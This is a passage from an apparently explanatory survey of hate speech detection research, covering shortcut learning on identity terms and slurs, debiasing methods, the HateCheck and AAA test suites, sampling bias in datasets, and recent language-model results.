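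If a model leans too heavily on a word, we can penalise it for doing so during training. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, did this with 25 identity terms, which they picked from the most heavily weighted words in a bag-of-words classifier. They measured the importance φ(w) of a word w by masking it and averaging the drop in BERT's score for "hateful" over many variations of the neighbouring words. Training then minimised

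loss = ordinary loss + α Σ φ(w)²

where the sum runs over the identity terms in the post and α sets the strength of the penalty. This discourages BERT from treating [GROUP] as hateful in every context, but BERT can still use [GROUP] in combination with other words.

They trained separately on random Gab posts and on Stormfront sentences, using 10 of the 25 terms for Stormfront. For new data, they used New York Times articles that mention the groups, and assumed that none were hateful. The F1 scores below are for the hateful class, on test posts from the same platform as the training data.

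| Model | Gab: F1 | Gab: articles flagged | Stormfront: F1 | Stormfront: articles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 59.6 | 24.4% | 45.2 | 33.2% |
| Bag of words, terms deleted | 53.4 | 10.3% | 43.9 | 18.7% |
| BERT | 67.9 | 22.2% | 55.4 | 7.7% |
| BERT, terms deleted | 63.4 | 10.2% | 54.6 | 7.5% |
| BERT, weak penalty | 69.5 | 16.8% | 55.6 | 6.1% |
| BERT, strong penalty | 66.7 | 9.9% | 55.0 | 4.6% |

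When trained on Gab, plain BERT scores 8 points higher on the benchmark than the bag-of-words model but flags nearly as many newspaper articles, so it handles identity terms hardly any better. When trained on Stormfront, it flags far fewer articles than the bag-of-words model. But articles differ from Gab posts in many other ways, so a model could also avoid flagging them by recognising newspaper style.

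The strong penalty more than halved the Gab model's false alarms and lowered F1 by only 1.2 points, about one standard error over ten training runs. Deleting the identity terms reduced false alarms just as much but lowered F1 by 4.5 points. We would expect this if identity terms are necessary but not sufficient, because deleting them also removes the information about who is being attacked.

If BERT still scores well after a cue is suppressed, it could learn from other evidence in the posts, but it may not have been using that evidence before.

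Ramponi and Tonelli trained models on each of four platforms and tried both hiding and deleting identity terms. They tested every model on its own platform and on the other three. They regard slurs, insults and "kill" as authentic artefacts of hate speech data, and neutral identity terms and words such as "people" as spurious ones. The table averages their results over the four training platforms. False alarms are measured on harmless posts that contain identity terms.

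| Training | Same platform: macro-F1 | Same platform: false alarms | Other platforms: macro-F1 | Other platforms: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.6 | 17.4% | 64.0 | 23.6% |
| Identity terms deleted | 72.0 | 13.3% | 62.6 | 17.2% |
| Identity terms hidden | 72.3 | 9.1% | 62.0 | 11.8% |
| Other spurious words hidden | 72.8 | 16.5% | 63.9 | 23.2% |

Hiding identity terms halved the false alarms on new platforms but lowered macro-F1 there by 2 points. If the terms were a pure shortcut, performance on new data should have improved. The largest loss, 6 points, occurred when a model trained on Reddit labeled Stormfront sentences, perhaps because people who name a minority on a white supremacist forum are more often attacking it. Ramponi and Tonelli call the terms spurious but also conclude that they play an important role in performance across platforms, so "necessary but not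 sufficient" describes them better.

Joshi and colleagues found the same pattern in their inference experiments. Accuracy hardly changed when they erased an irrelevant cue (two exclamation marks) from RoBERTa's internal representation of a text, but it fell sharply when they erased a necessary one, the overlap between the two sentences.

### Training a model to correct a word counter

Swear words are harder for a classifier to do without. Zhou and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large together with a simple classifier that only counted words from a list. Because the word counter already handled the posts that those words identified as toxic, training rewarded RoBERTa more for learning other signs of toxicity. They then discarded the word counter and used RoBERTa alone. One version of the list contained only swear words, and the other added slurs and identity terms.

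| RoBERTa-large | Accuracy | F1, toxic class | False alarms with swear words | False alarms with identity terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.2 | 92.3 | 64.7% | 10.2% |
| Against swear words | 89.7 | 85.6 | 43.7% | 14.0% |
| Against the full list | 90.4 | 86.9 | 44.6% | 11.2% |

False alarms on harmless tweets with swear words fell by about a third, but F1 fell by 5 to 7 points, and false alarms on identity terms rose slightly. False alarm rates for slurs, reported separately, were 71% to 86%, but the fractions suggest that these rates are based on only about 14 harmless tweets.

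The loss of accuracy doesn't prove that ordinary RoBERTa was using a shortcut, because "toxic" in this dataset includes abusive language, and swearing is fair evidence of that. Some of the lost points may also come from tweets that annotators labelled toxic just because they contained a swear word. Zhou and colleagues also tested the models on 3,000 new handwritten sentences, in which the toxic ones contain almost no swear words. Both versions beat ordinary RoBERTa there, but no model did well.

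They also tried keeping only a third of the training tweets, chosen by how hard or ambiguous they were for the model. This preserved F1 and reduced false alarms on identity terms from 10.2% to between 6% and 7%, but false alarms on swear words hardly changed. When Ramponi and Tonelli kept only the most ambiguous third on their four platforms, performance on new platforms usually got worse and the effect on false alarms was mixed.

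### Training on edited posts

Another approach is to add counterfactual examples to the training data. These are posts that people have edited as little as possible to reverse the correct label. "[GROUP] are vermin" might become "[GROUP] are not vermin" or "rats are vermin". In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) trained BERT and a TF-IDF logistic regression, either on original posts only or on an equal mix of originals and edits. They tested both models only on data from outside the training collection, so the experiment doesn't show how the edits affect the score on the original benchmark.

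| Test data | Model | Macro-F1, originals | Macro-F1, with edits | False alarms, originals | False alarms, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets with identity terms | TF-IDF | 0.40 | 0.58 | 12% | 31% |
| Tweets with identity terms | BERT | 0.60 | 0.65 | 36% | 43% |
| HateCheck | TF-IDF | 0.52 | 0.61 | 45% | 50% |
| HateCheck | BERT | 0.67 | 0.88 | 24% | 8% |

HateCheck is a set of short test sentences, most of them generated from templates. With edits, macro-F1 rose in all four comparisons, but false alarms also rose in three of them. TF-IDF's low false-alarm rate of 12% doesn't show that it classifies well, because it also missed 93% of the hateful tweets.

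The edits widened the gap between BERT and the baseline on HateCheck from 15 to 27 points. This makes sense if they teach a model how words combine. But on the real tweets the gap shrank from 20 to 7 points, so the edits didn't increase BERT's advantage in general. The edited posts may also be closer in style to HateCheck's sentences than to tweets.

Many of the edits change the identity term itself, which can teach a model that the term is what separates hateful from harmless speech. BERT models trained only on these edits had high false alarm rates on HateCheck. Training on a mix of these and edits to other parts of the sentence, such as added negation, reduced the false alarms without lowering F1.

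### Finding the cues automatically

All these methods need someone to decide which words are suspect. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated that step for CivilComments, a large set of online comments labelled for toxicity. A language model proposed simple rules, such as whether a comment contains a certain kind of word, and the researchers kept ten that predicted the label. Six of them involved identity terms. An automatic search for the ten most predictive single words found only insults.

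To check whether BERT and RoBERTa used these cues, the researchers had GPT-4o edit each cue out of real comments while keeping their meaning, then measured how far the predicted probability of the associated label fell. Tests in which GPT-4o could remove several cues at once showed that both models used all ten. Tests that removed one cue at a time confirmed nine for BERT.

They then retrained BERT's last layer on a sample in which each cue was equally common in toxic and harmless comments. Across 16 groups of comments (eight identities, each with toxic and harmless comments), accuracy on the worst group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. RoBERTa's accuracy on its worst group rose from 55.7% to 72.1%. Before retraining, it was lower than BERT's, so RoBERTa's more thorough pretraining had not made it fairer on this measure.

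The same check found no shortcuts in film reviews, even though the sentiment words it tested were strongly correlated with the label. Ravuru and Srivastava say this is correct because sentiment words are what the task measures. But the check may find no shortcuts simply because an edit that removes "wonderful" and keeps the review positive has to add a word like "excellent", so the prediction should stay the same. Removing a [SLUR] from a post while keeping it just as hateful would be similar, and a model that relies on [SLUR]s might well pass the check.

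## Test suites built from paired sentences

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known collection of test sentences that keep a slur or a group name and change the words around it. Sen and colleagues used it in their experiment on edited posts. *HateCheck* contains 3,728 short English texts. Every harmless text is a slightly altered version of a hateful one, so "I hate [GROUP]" becomes "I love [GROUP]". Two nearly identical texts with opposite correct labels are a contrast pair, and a collection of these pairs is often called a contrast set.

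### How Röttger and colleagues built HateCheck

Röttger and colleagues began with a list of 59 abilities that a hate speech detector should have, drawn from earlier research and from interviews with 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. Interviewees' most common concern was that moderation systems flag people who quote hate to condemn it. The researchers kept 29 abilities that a single text with a clear label can test. They dropped humour, for example, because people disagree about which jokes are hateful.

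Each ability has its own functional test, a set of cases with the same correct label. Eighteen tests contain hateful texts and eleven contain harmless ones. The researchers created most cases by filling templates such as "[GROUP] are scum" with each of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

Ten trained annotators then checked the labels, five for each case. Fewer than four of the five agreed with the intended label on 22 of the original 3,901 cases. The researchers removed those cases and all others from the same templates, 173 in total. Agreement was 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.46 on a similar scale for HateXplain. Wrong labels are therefore much less of a concern here than on ordinary benchmarks.

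### Results for four detectors

In late 2020 and early 2021, Röttger and colleagues tested two BERT models and two commercial services, Perspective from Google Jigsaw and SiftNinja from Two Hat. They trained one BERT model on the Davidson tweets and the other on the Founta tweets, after merging all labels except "hateful" into "not hateful". The table shows the percentage of cases each detector flagged as hateful. A good detector has high percentages in the hateful rows and low percentages in the harmless ones.

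| Test | Correct label | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong dislike, "I hate [GROUP]" | hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Positive statements, "I love [GROUP]" | harmless | 78.3 | 47.1 | 46.0 | 0.0 |
| Neutral statements, "I live with two [GROUP]" | harmless | 79.4 | 41.3 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| Negated praise, "[GROUP] lives do not matter" | hateful | 85.0 | 60.7 | 96.4 | 2.9 |
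| Negated hate, "No [GROUP] deserves to die" | harmless | 87.2 | 88.0 | 96.2 | 3.8 |
| Dehumanisation, "[GROUP] are scum" | hateful | 91.4 | 80.7 | 98.6 | 10.0 |
| Counter speech that quotes hate | harmless | 73.4 | 67.1 | 84.4 | 20.2 |
| Slurs used hatefully | hateful | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Reclaimed slurs | harmless | 60.5 | 66.7 | 71.6 | 81.5 |
| Swear words used hatefully | hateful | 82.9 | 72.9 | 100.0 | 1.4 |
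| Swear words used harmlessly | harmless | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Abuse of an individual, "You make me sick" | harmless | 72.3 | 44.6 | 15.4 | 0.0 |

The BERT model trained on the Davidson tweets did very badly on the harmless tests, correctly classifying 12.8% of negated hate, 20.6% of neutral statements and 26.6% of counter speech that quotes hate. Its accuracy over the whole suite was 63.2%, and the Founta model's was 60.2%. Since 68.8% of the cases are hateful, a program that flagged everything would have been more accurate than either model. Yet both models had a macro-F1 of about 0.70 on held-out tweets from their own datasets.

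The paired rows also show that some of the good results mean little. The Davidson model flagged 88.6% of the statements of dislike, but it also flagged 78.3% of the positive statements, so only the 10-point difference can come from anything besides the group's name. The difference is 44 points for the Founta model and 53 for Perspective, so those two do respond to more than the name. But a TF-IDF classifier can do that too, by giving the words "hate" and "love" different weights. Negation is harder for a classifier that only counts words, and on the negation pairs Perspective flagged about 96% of both the hateful and the harmless statements.

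Some of these false alarms may come from the cut-off. Röttger and colleagues gave the rare hateful tweets extra weight in training, which makes a model more likely to flag a sentence as hateful. HateCheck uses only the final label, so a model that scores "I love [GROUP]" at 0.6 and "I hate [GROUP]" at 0.99 gets the same result as one that scores both at 0.99.

### One decision per slur

The Davidson model flagged 60.4% of the hateful slur cases and 60.5% of the reclaimed ones, in which members of a group use a slur for themselves without hatred. These similar rates don't prove that BERT can't tell the two uses apart, because the two tests use different sets of slurs. The hateful cases contain 18 slurs against all seven groups, while the reclaimed cases contain five, against Black people, gay people and women, and only four slurs are in both sets. BERT may have missed some hateful cases because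 those slurs were rare in its training data, in which case the similarity of the two rates is partly a coincidence.

The results for individual slurs are better evidence. This table shows how many reclaimed uses each detector wrongly flagged.

| Reclaimed slur | Cases | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial [SLUR], in-group spelling | 19 | 2 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
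| Homophobic [SLUR], short form | 16 | 16 | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| The same [SLUR], long form | 16 | 16 | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| Another homophobic [SLUR] | 15 | 15 | 4 | 3 | 15 |
| Misogynistic [SLUR] | 15 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

In most rows, a detector flagged either nearly all of the cases or nearly none. We would expect this if it gave each slur a fixed label regardless of the rest of the sentence.

Even the correct answers fit this explanation. The Davidson model labelled 17 of the 19 reclaimed uses of the racial [SLUR] as not hateful. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that variants of that word are among the strongest signs of the "offensive" label in the Davidson tweets, and Röttger and colleagues had counted "offensive" as not hateful. The model could therefore have been right about these sentences without recognising that the use was friendly. Testing it on hateful sentences with the same five slurs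 would show whether it had.

### Tests that a crude rule would pass

All the detectors except SiftNinja did well on both hateful and harmless swearing. Röttger and colleagues take this as a sign that the models can distinguish between different uses of a swear word. But the hateful cases name a group, and the harmless ones, such as a wish to get out of some place, do not. A rule that flags group names would therefore pass both tests, and the Davidson model does flag most sentences that contain one. A harder test would add sentences that use swear words to praise a group.

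Group names can't be the whole explanation, though, since the Davidson model also flagged 72% of the abuse aimed at individuals.

SiftNinja was right on 86.6% of the harmless cases because it flagged very little. It flagged only 9.0% of the hateful cases and 13.4% of the harmless ones, so it was more likely to flag a harmless case than a hateful one. It flagged at least half of the cases in only three tests, all of which involve slurs or harmless words that can also be used as slurs. Of the four detectors, it behaves most like a simple list of slurs.

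The five tests of unusual spelling have a similar weakness. They contain 760 cases with changes such as missing letters, added spaces and digits in place of letters, and every case is hateful. A model that treated unusual spelling itself as a sign of hate would classify them all correctly.

### Word counters on HateCheck

Sen and colleagues' TF-IDF classifier, trained on ordinary posts, scored 15 macro-F1 points below BERT on HateCheck. That gap is larger than on most of the ordinary benchmarks, as we would hope from a suite designed to defeat simple rules. But BERT scored only 0.67, and flagging every test case as hateful would score 0.41. These totals don't show which tests the TF-IDF classifier failed.

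*AAA* (Calabrese, Bevilacqua and colleagues, 2021) reports results for individual tests. The word baseline was an SVM on plain word counts, without TF-IDF weighting, trained on tweets labelled racist or sexist by Waseem and others. It correctly classified 86% of HateCheck's neutral and positive statements about groups, 92% of the counter speech that quotes hate, and 87% of the counter speech that refers to it without quoting it. BERT, trained on the same tweets, scored between 90% and 97% on these four tests.

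The word-counting SVM scored 92% on counter speech, where BERT trained on the Davidson tweets scored 27%. This is weak evidence against the idea that the test requires context, because all four tests contain only harmless cases and a program that never flags anything would score 100%. The SVM found only 54.5% of the abusive tweets in its own test data, so it probably passed mainly because it tends not to flag text.

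### Attacks built from a model's own data

Calabrese and colleagues think a fixed suite such as HateCheck can't catch the shortcuts peculiar to each dataset. If a model learned from its training tweets that "football" means sexism, for instance, none of HateCheck's sentences will reveal it. Their metric, AAA (Adversarial Attacks against Abuse), therefore builds its cases from the training and test data of the model under examination. It alters posts in four ways:

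- **Quotation:** it puts an abusive post in quotation marks inside a sentence that doesn't endorse it. The correct label becomes harmless.
- **Joining:** it puts an abusive post in front of a harmless one. The correct label of the whole is abusive.
- **Harmless decoys:** it adds to an abusive post one to five hashtags made from words that are typical of harmless training posts. The post is still abusive.
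- **Abusive decoys:** it adds to a harmless post hashtags made from words that are typical of abusive training posts, leaving out any in a lexicon of hateful words. The post is still harmless.

If Q, J, H and A are the percentages of correct predictions on the four kinds of case, then

AAA = (Q × J × H × A)^(1/4)

Random guessing scores 50, and a model that flags everything scores 0. Calabrese and colleagues tested the SVM, an ordinary BERT model, and BERT with Kennedy and colleagues' penalty on identity terms. They counted both the hateful and the offensive Davidson tweets as abusive.

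| Training data | Model | F1, original posts | Quotation | Joining | Harmless decoys | Abusive decoys | AAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem | SVM | 82.2 | 51.9 | 45.5 | 33.3 | 59.5 | 46.5 |
| Waseem | BERT | 84.4 | 35.2 | 61.9 | 51.3 | 60.3 | 50.9 |
| Waseem | BERT with penalty | 82.2 | 19.6 | 74.1 | 73.6 | 40.0 | 45.5 |
| Davidson | SVM | 91.8 | 9.7 | 79.1 | 54.0 | 51.8 | 38.2 |
| Davidson | BERT | 95.8 | 4.1 | 96.9 | 95.6 | 41.5 | 35.5 |
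| Davidson | BERT with penalty | 94.4 | 1.2 | 99.3 | 97.9 | 26.9 | 23.7 |

On the Davidson data, the word-counting SVM has a higher AAA than BERT, although its F1 is 4 points lower. The SVM missed 7.6% of the abusive tweets before they were put in quotation marks, and any that it still misses afterwards count as successes. These tweets probably account for most of its 9.7% on the quotation test, so its higher AAA is not evidence that it copes better with context. Calabrese and colleagues make the same point about the models that seem to do best on quotations. With BERT's 4.1% on that test, the SVM's AAA would be only 30.9, because a few points on the lowest of the four scores can outweigh a large difference elsewhere.

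The quotation scores on the Davidson data are also probably too harsh. Most of the "abusive" tweets there are labeled "offensive", and a tweet that quotes a string of swear words may still be offensive. Calabrese and colleagues advise against using AAA where even quoting an offensive word breaks the rules.

The penalty on identity terms seems to have backfired, since the penalised BERT has the lowest AAA on both datasets. Calabrese and colleagues suspect that the model came to rely more on other words typical of abusive posts. When they used only the 25 penalised terms as decoys on the Waseem data, the penalised BERT did somewhat better than plain BERT (56.9% against 50.0%). But it also flagged more harmless tweets than plain BERT without decoys, so a lower effective cut-off could explain much of the result.

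### The same F1 from different rules

Calabrese, Ross and Lapata (2022), in *Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling*, trained RoBERTa five times on the same data, changing only the random seed. The data came from *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen et al., 2021). Over several rounds, annotators wrote hateful and harmless posts meant to fool a classifier trained on 11 earlier datasets.

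The harmless posts in the sample are therefore similar to hateful ones. Most lack only one element of hate speech, or quote hate to oppose it. "Artists are parasites", for example, has a target and a dehumanising comparison, but artists are not a protected group.

The last three columns give the percentage of correct answers on harmless HateCheck cases.

| Run | F1 | AAA | Neutral statements | Positive statements | Abuse of individuals |
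|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0 | 52.3 | 58.6 | 49.1 | 72.3 |
| 2 | 79.0 | 54.1 | 61.4 | 54.8 | 50.8 |
| 3 | 80.5 | 56.7 | 52.9 | 75.7 | 56.9 |
| 4 | 80.7 | 47.2 | 34.3 | 62.9 | 56.9 |
| 5 | 80.7 | 35.7 | 21.4 | 23.3 | 52.3 |

Runs 4 and 5 have identical F1 scores, but their AAA scores are almost 12 points apart. Run 4 recognised 63% of the positive statements about groups as harmless, while run 5 recognised only 23%. McCoy and colleagues' 100 versions of BERT showed the same pattern in natural language inference.

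It also means that HateCheck results from a single training run are unreliable. On neutral statements, the standard deviation across the five runs was 17 points, so two runs would typically differ by about 24. The two BERT models that Röttger and colleagues tested differ by 38 points on the same test. They may be right to attribute such differences to the training data, but chance could have contributed a good deal. However, the RoBERTa models were trained on fewer than 3,000 posts, and models trained on tens of thousands of tweets probably vary less.

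AAA sometimes penalises a model for a correct answer. Calabrese and colleagues mention that adding "#kill" to a harmless post about a group can turn it into a threat, yet the metric still counts "harmless" as the correct label.

### Training on the test suite

An obvious remedy for a model that fails on negation or counter speech is to train it on examples of them. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HateCheck*, tried this with BERT. They trained it on parts of HateCheck and tested it on the rest. In separate runs, they excluded from training one functional test, one identity group, or a whole class of related tests, such as all those involving negation.

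BERT improved on tests and groups that it hadn't trained on. It improved most on the groups, as expected, because the sentences about a new group come from the same templates. Accuracy on the classes missing from its training fell slightly, by an amount that could be chance. Macro-F1 on the Davidson and Founta tweets fell significantly. BERT had apparently learned to handle HateCheck's sentences and similar ones, with little benefit for hate speech detection in general.

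Some of the new errors show what BERT had learned instead. One Davidson tweet asking for a scholarship has a space after every letter in its opening words. Before the extra training, BERT gave it a 98% probability of being harmless, and afterwards 1%. A harmless Founta tweet with digits in the middle of words went from 98% to 0.1%. Luz de Araujo and Roth list these among the largest changes, so they aren't typical. HateCheck was designed to expose shortcuts, but all of its cases with spaced-out letters or digits for letters are hateful, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut from them.

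### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, tested three fairly small open language models without giving them any labelled examples. They used HateCheck and a sample of *Learning from the Worst* with the same share of hateful texts. These are the macro-F1 scores when the prompt contained no definition of hate speech:

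| Model | HateCheck | *Learning from the Worst* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 8 billion parameters | 0.848 | 0.721 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.786 | 0.561 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.722 | 0.610 |

All three did worse on the posts people wrote to fool a classifier. A model can also have a respectable overall score on HateCheck while failing nearly all of one test. Llama-3 misclassified 93.75% of the counter speech that quotes hate, a higher error rate than that of the 2020 BERT models. Melis and colleagues conclude that language models still rely on specific words or sentence structures.

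Adding a note to Mistral's prompt that some offensive statements are not hate speech reduced its error rate on misleading harmless cases from 35% to 23%, but also made it miss more of the hateful ones.

By 2026, the picture had changed a lot. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ran four models from Chinese companies on HateCheck in September. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on hateful cases and the accuracy on harmless ones, so that flagging everything gives 0.50. Converting the earlier results to the same measure gives this comparison:

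| Model | Tested | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SiftNinja | 2021 | 0.48 |
| BERT (Davidson) | 2020 | 0.56 |
| BERT (Founta) | 2020 | 0.57 |
| Perspective | 2020 | 0.69 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 2026 | 0.953 |
| Hy4 Preview | 2026 | 0.959 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 2026 | 0.965 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 2026 | 0.966 |

A rule based only on slurs and group names could not come close to the last four scores. Even MiniMax, the weakest of the four overall, correctly classified 84% of the counter speech that quotes hate.

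Many of the remaining errors are arguably disagreements about definitions. All four models were wrong on the same 26 cases. Of these, 24 are abuse, such as "You are human garbage", aimed at individuals or at groups that HateCheck doesn't count as protected, and the models labelled them hateful. Reclaimed slurs are still difficult and account for 8 of GLM's 13 false alarms on cases about Black people.

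Wang and Song compared sentences that differ only in the group they name. Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and for DeepSeek the difference was 4.4 points. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand [GROUP] like you" as hateful when the group was trans people but as personal dislike when it was women. Adding a definition that lists sex as a protected characteristic did not reliably reduce the difference.

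A single word can still decide the label, though much less often than it used to. Changing the group altered Hy4's answer on 10.5% of the hateful templates and MiniMax's on 0.9%. The BERT model trained on the Davidson tweets was right on only 35% of the template cases about women, compared with 69% to 74% for the other groups.

Wang and Song also scored contrast pairs, counting a pair as correct only if the model labels both sentences correctly. HateCheck has 600 pairs with opposite labels and 1,446 with the same label. The pair scores were almost exactly the product of the accuracies on the two halves, so they added little information about these models. Pair scoring is more useful for a model that flags nearly everything. The Davidson model was right on 85% of hateful negations, but if we paired each with a harmless one, it could get at most 13% of the pairs right.

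Newer suites extend the method to other languages. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) covers low-resource Southeast Asian languages, including Indonesian and Tagalog, and tests language models before and after fine-tuning on hate speech data.

### Leaked answers and unexplained failures

HateCheck's sentences and labels have been public for years, so a recent language model may have seen them in training. Melis and colleagues suspect this of Llama-3 because it did best on HateCheck without a definition in the prompt. This is weak evidence, since Llama-3 also did best without one on a set of real social media posts. All four 2026 models got the same 26 cases wrong, which suggests that they hadn't simply memorised the labels. But seeing some of the test data in training could still have raised their scores, and only testing them on newly written sentences would rule that out.

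The sentences are also easier to read than most real posts. They average nine words, one researcher wrote most of them, and the suite leaves out anything that needs a thread or an image to interpret. Röttger and colleagues say that a good result shows only that a model lacks a particular weakness.

A bad result is ambiguous too, because a model can fail either because it lacked suitable training examples or because it can't use context. Calabrese and colleagues (2022) give an example. Suppose someone has been told only that "Immigrants are parasites" is abusive and "I love artists" is not. They can't know how to label "Artists are parasites", however well they understand it, because they haven't been told whether the rules protect professions. HateCheck has 62 cases of abuse against professions and other unprotected groups, and the Davidson model flagged 65% of them. Some of those errors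 may come from training data that never showed the rule, rather than from a shortcut.

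## Transfer to new datasets and the effect of how posts were collected

Hateful posts are rare. Founta et al. estimated that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, as Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer note in *Detection of Abusive Language* (2019). A researcher who labelled 10,000 random tweets might therefore find as few as ten abusive ones. Most dataset builders instead collect posts by keyword, topic or author, a method called focused sampling. This saves a lot of labelling, but it can turn ordinary words into predictors of hate.

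### How collecting posts makes a word predictive

Suppose a researcher runs two searches. The first finds 400 posts from an argument about women who commentate on football, 300 of them hateful. The second finds 600 posts about a cooking show, 30 of them hateful. "Football" occurs in 80% of both the hateful and the harmless posts from the first search, and in none from the second.

| | Hateful | Harmless |
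|---|---|---|
| Contains "football" | 240 | 80 |
| Does not contain it | 90 | 590 |

Within the football argument, the word "football" does not help distinguish hateful posts from others. In the combined dataset, however, 75% of the posts containing the word are hateful, compared with 13% of the others. A program that flags every post containing "football" has an accuracy of 83% and an F1 of 0.74 for the hateful class, but it would be useless on an ordinary sports forum. Collecting posts by author has a similar effect, because a classifier learns to associate a few people's favourite subjects and phrases with hate.

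TF-IDF and BERT can both learn to rely on topic words such as "football", so focused sampling tends to raise both scores and can shrink the gap between them. Suppose that without such cues TF-IDF would classify 70% of posts correctly and BERT 80%. If topic words reveal the label of half the posts, both models get that half right, and their scores rise to 85% and 90%. The gap falls from 10 points to 5, although BERT still leads by 10 points on the other half.

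Two of the most widely used Twitter datasets come from focused sampling. Starting from the Hatebase list, Davidson and colleagues collected 85.4 million tweets from 33,458 users, according to Malik and colleagues, and sampled about 25,000 of those tweets.

According to Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko's *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020), Waseem and Hovy collected tweets by searching for common slurs and terms relating to minorities, and for users who often used them. They labelled about 16,900 tweets racist, sexist or neither, and an outside expert reviewed the labels. Many of the sexist tweets are about women as football commentators. Wiegand and colleagues found that two accounts wrote over 70% of the sexist tweets and one account wrote 99% of the racist ones.

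### What happens when sampling bias is reduced

Wiegand and colleagues trained FastText, a classifier that averages word vectors and largely ignores word order, on six datasets. They merged each dataset's labels into "abusive" and "not abusive". In the table, "boosted random" means a random sample with extra posts that were likely to be abusive. The third column gives the share of abusive posts that contain a word from a list of abusive words.

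| Dataset | Sampling | Abusive posts with a listed word | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle (Wikipedia comments) | boosted random | 76.9% | 88.2 |
| Founta | boosted random | 75.9% | 87.3 |
| Razavi | boosted random | 64.7% | 83.3 |
| Warner | focused | 51.3% | 71.8 |
| Waseem and Hovy | focused | 44.4% | 80.5 |
| Kumar (Facebook) | focused | 32.7% | 70.4 |

Abuse without abusive words should be harder for a word-based classifier to detect. Scores do drop from the top of the table to the bottom, except on the Waseem and Hovy tweets, and topic words seem to explain that exception. The ten words most strongly associated with abuse in the Founta data are all insults, swear words or slurs, while the Waseem and Hovy list includes "commentator", "football" and "announcer".

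A classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy tweets flagged 70% of 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport, though at most 5% were abusive. Removing 25 topic words from the dataset and retraining lowered macro-F1 from 80.5 to 74.7. Removing the 17 search terms instead lowered it to 76.3. The full effect is probably larger, because the researchers looked for topic words only among the 100 most predictive words.

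They also tested each classifier on the other datasets. Among the three boosted random datasets, where most abuse is explicit, macro-F1 averages 86 when a model is tested on its own dataset and 77 when it is tested on another of the three. Among the three focused datasets, where much of the abuse is implicit, the average falls from 74 to 58. The larger drop in the focused datasets, about 16 points compared with 9, supports their conclusion that implicit abuse makes the problem worse.

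The pattern depends on that grouping, though. If we average over all five outside training sets, scores fall by 12 points on the Facebook posts and by 20 on the Wikipedia comments. The focused datasets also cover different kinds of abuse, such as antisemitism and sexism, so sampling alone may not explain the poor transfer between them.

### The same comparison within one source

The six datasets come from different websites, so the website and the sampling method could both affect the scores. In *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Razo and Kübler (2020) avoided this problem by drawing both kinds of sample from the same collection, first the Wikipedia comments and then the much larger CivilComments, in samples of 20,000 comments. For the focused samples, they chose comments with topic words such as "immigration" and "feminism". Their classifier was an SVM on single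 words and runs of two or three words.

| Source | Sampling | Share abusive | F1, abusive class | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | random | 9.5% | 65.6 | 81.4 |
| Wikipedia | by topic | 6.2% | 52.0 | 74.8 |
| CivilComments | random | 8.1% | 33.7 | 64.9 |
| CivilComments | by topic | 9.3% | 28.9 | 62.2 |

The last column averages the paper's two class scores. Razo and Kübler put the difference between the sampling methods at about 1%, which is hard to reconcile with gaps of 14 and 5 points in F1 for the abusive class. But their main conclusion holds. The source of the text matters more here than the sampling method, since changing it from Wikipedia to CivilComments under random sampling lowers the score by 32 points.

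Razo and Kübler found a word from their hand-checked list in 64% of the abusive comments in the random sample and 65% in the topic sample, so implicit abuse doesn't explain the 14-point gap on Wikipedia. The choice of topic also mattered. When they used only comments from CivilComments that mention "Trump", F1 for the abusive class was 38.9, higher than with either of the other sampling methods.

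The criticism of the Waseem and Hovy data mostly still holds despite these results. If every comment contains "Trump", the name cannot predict the label, just as "football" predicted nothing within the first search in the example above. The problem in that example came from combining a mostly hateful search with a mostly harmless one. Razo and Kübler also trained and tested on the same kind of sample each time, so they didn't measure how well a classifier trained on focused data works on other kinds of data.

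### Near-perfect scores and how they arose

Mistakes in testing can raise scores even more than focused sampling does. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, reran two LSTM-based systems with published F1 scores of 93% and 94% on the Waseem and Hovy tweets.

The first system, from 2017, learned its word vectors from all the labelled tweets, including the ones it was later tested on. The second, from 2018, copied hateful tweets to make up for their shortage, but did so before splitting the data into training and test parts. With three copies of each hateful tweet and 15% of the data held out, about 98% (1 − 0.15²) of the hateful test tweets would have a copy in the training part. The 38% that Arango and colleagues give is the share of all hateful tweets with copies in both parts, which is lower because most of the others have no copy in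 the test part.

They corrected both mistakes and then made the test harder. These are the macro-F1 scores:

| Test | 2017 system | 2018 system |
|---|---|---|
| Original procedure | 93.1 | 94.5 |
| Corrected procedure | 73.1 | 79.6 |
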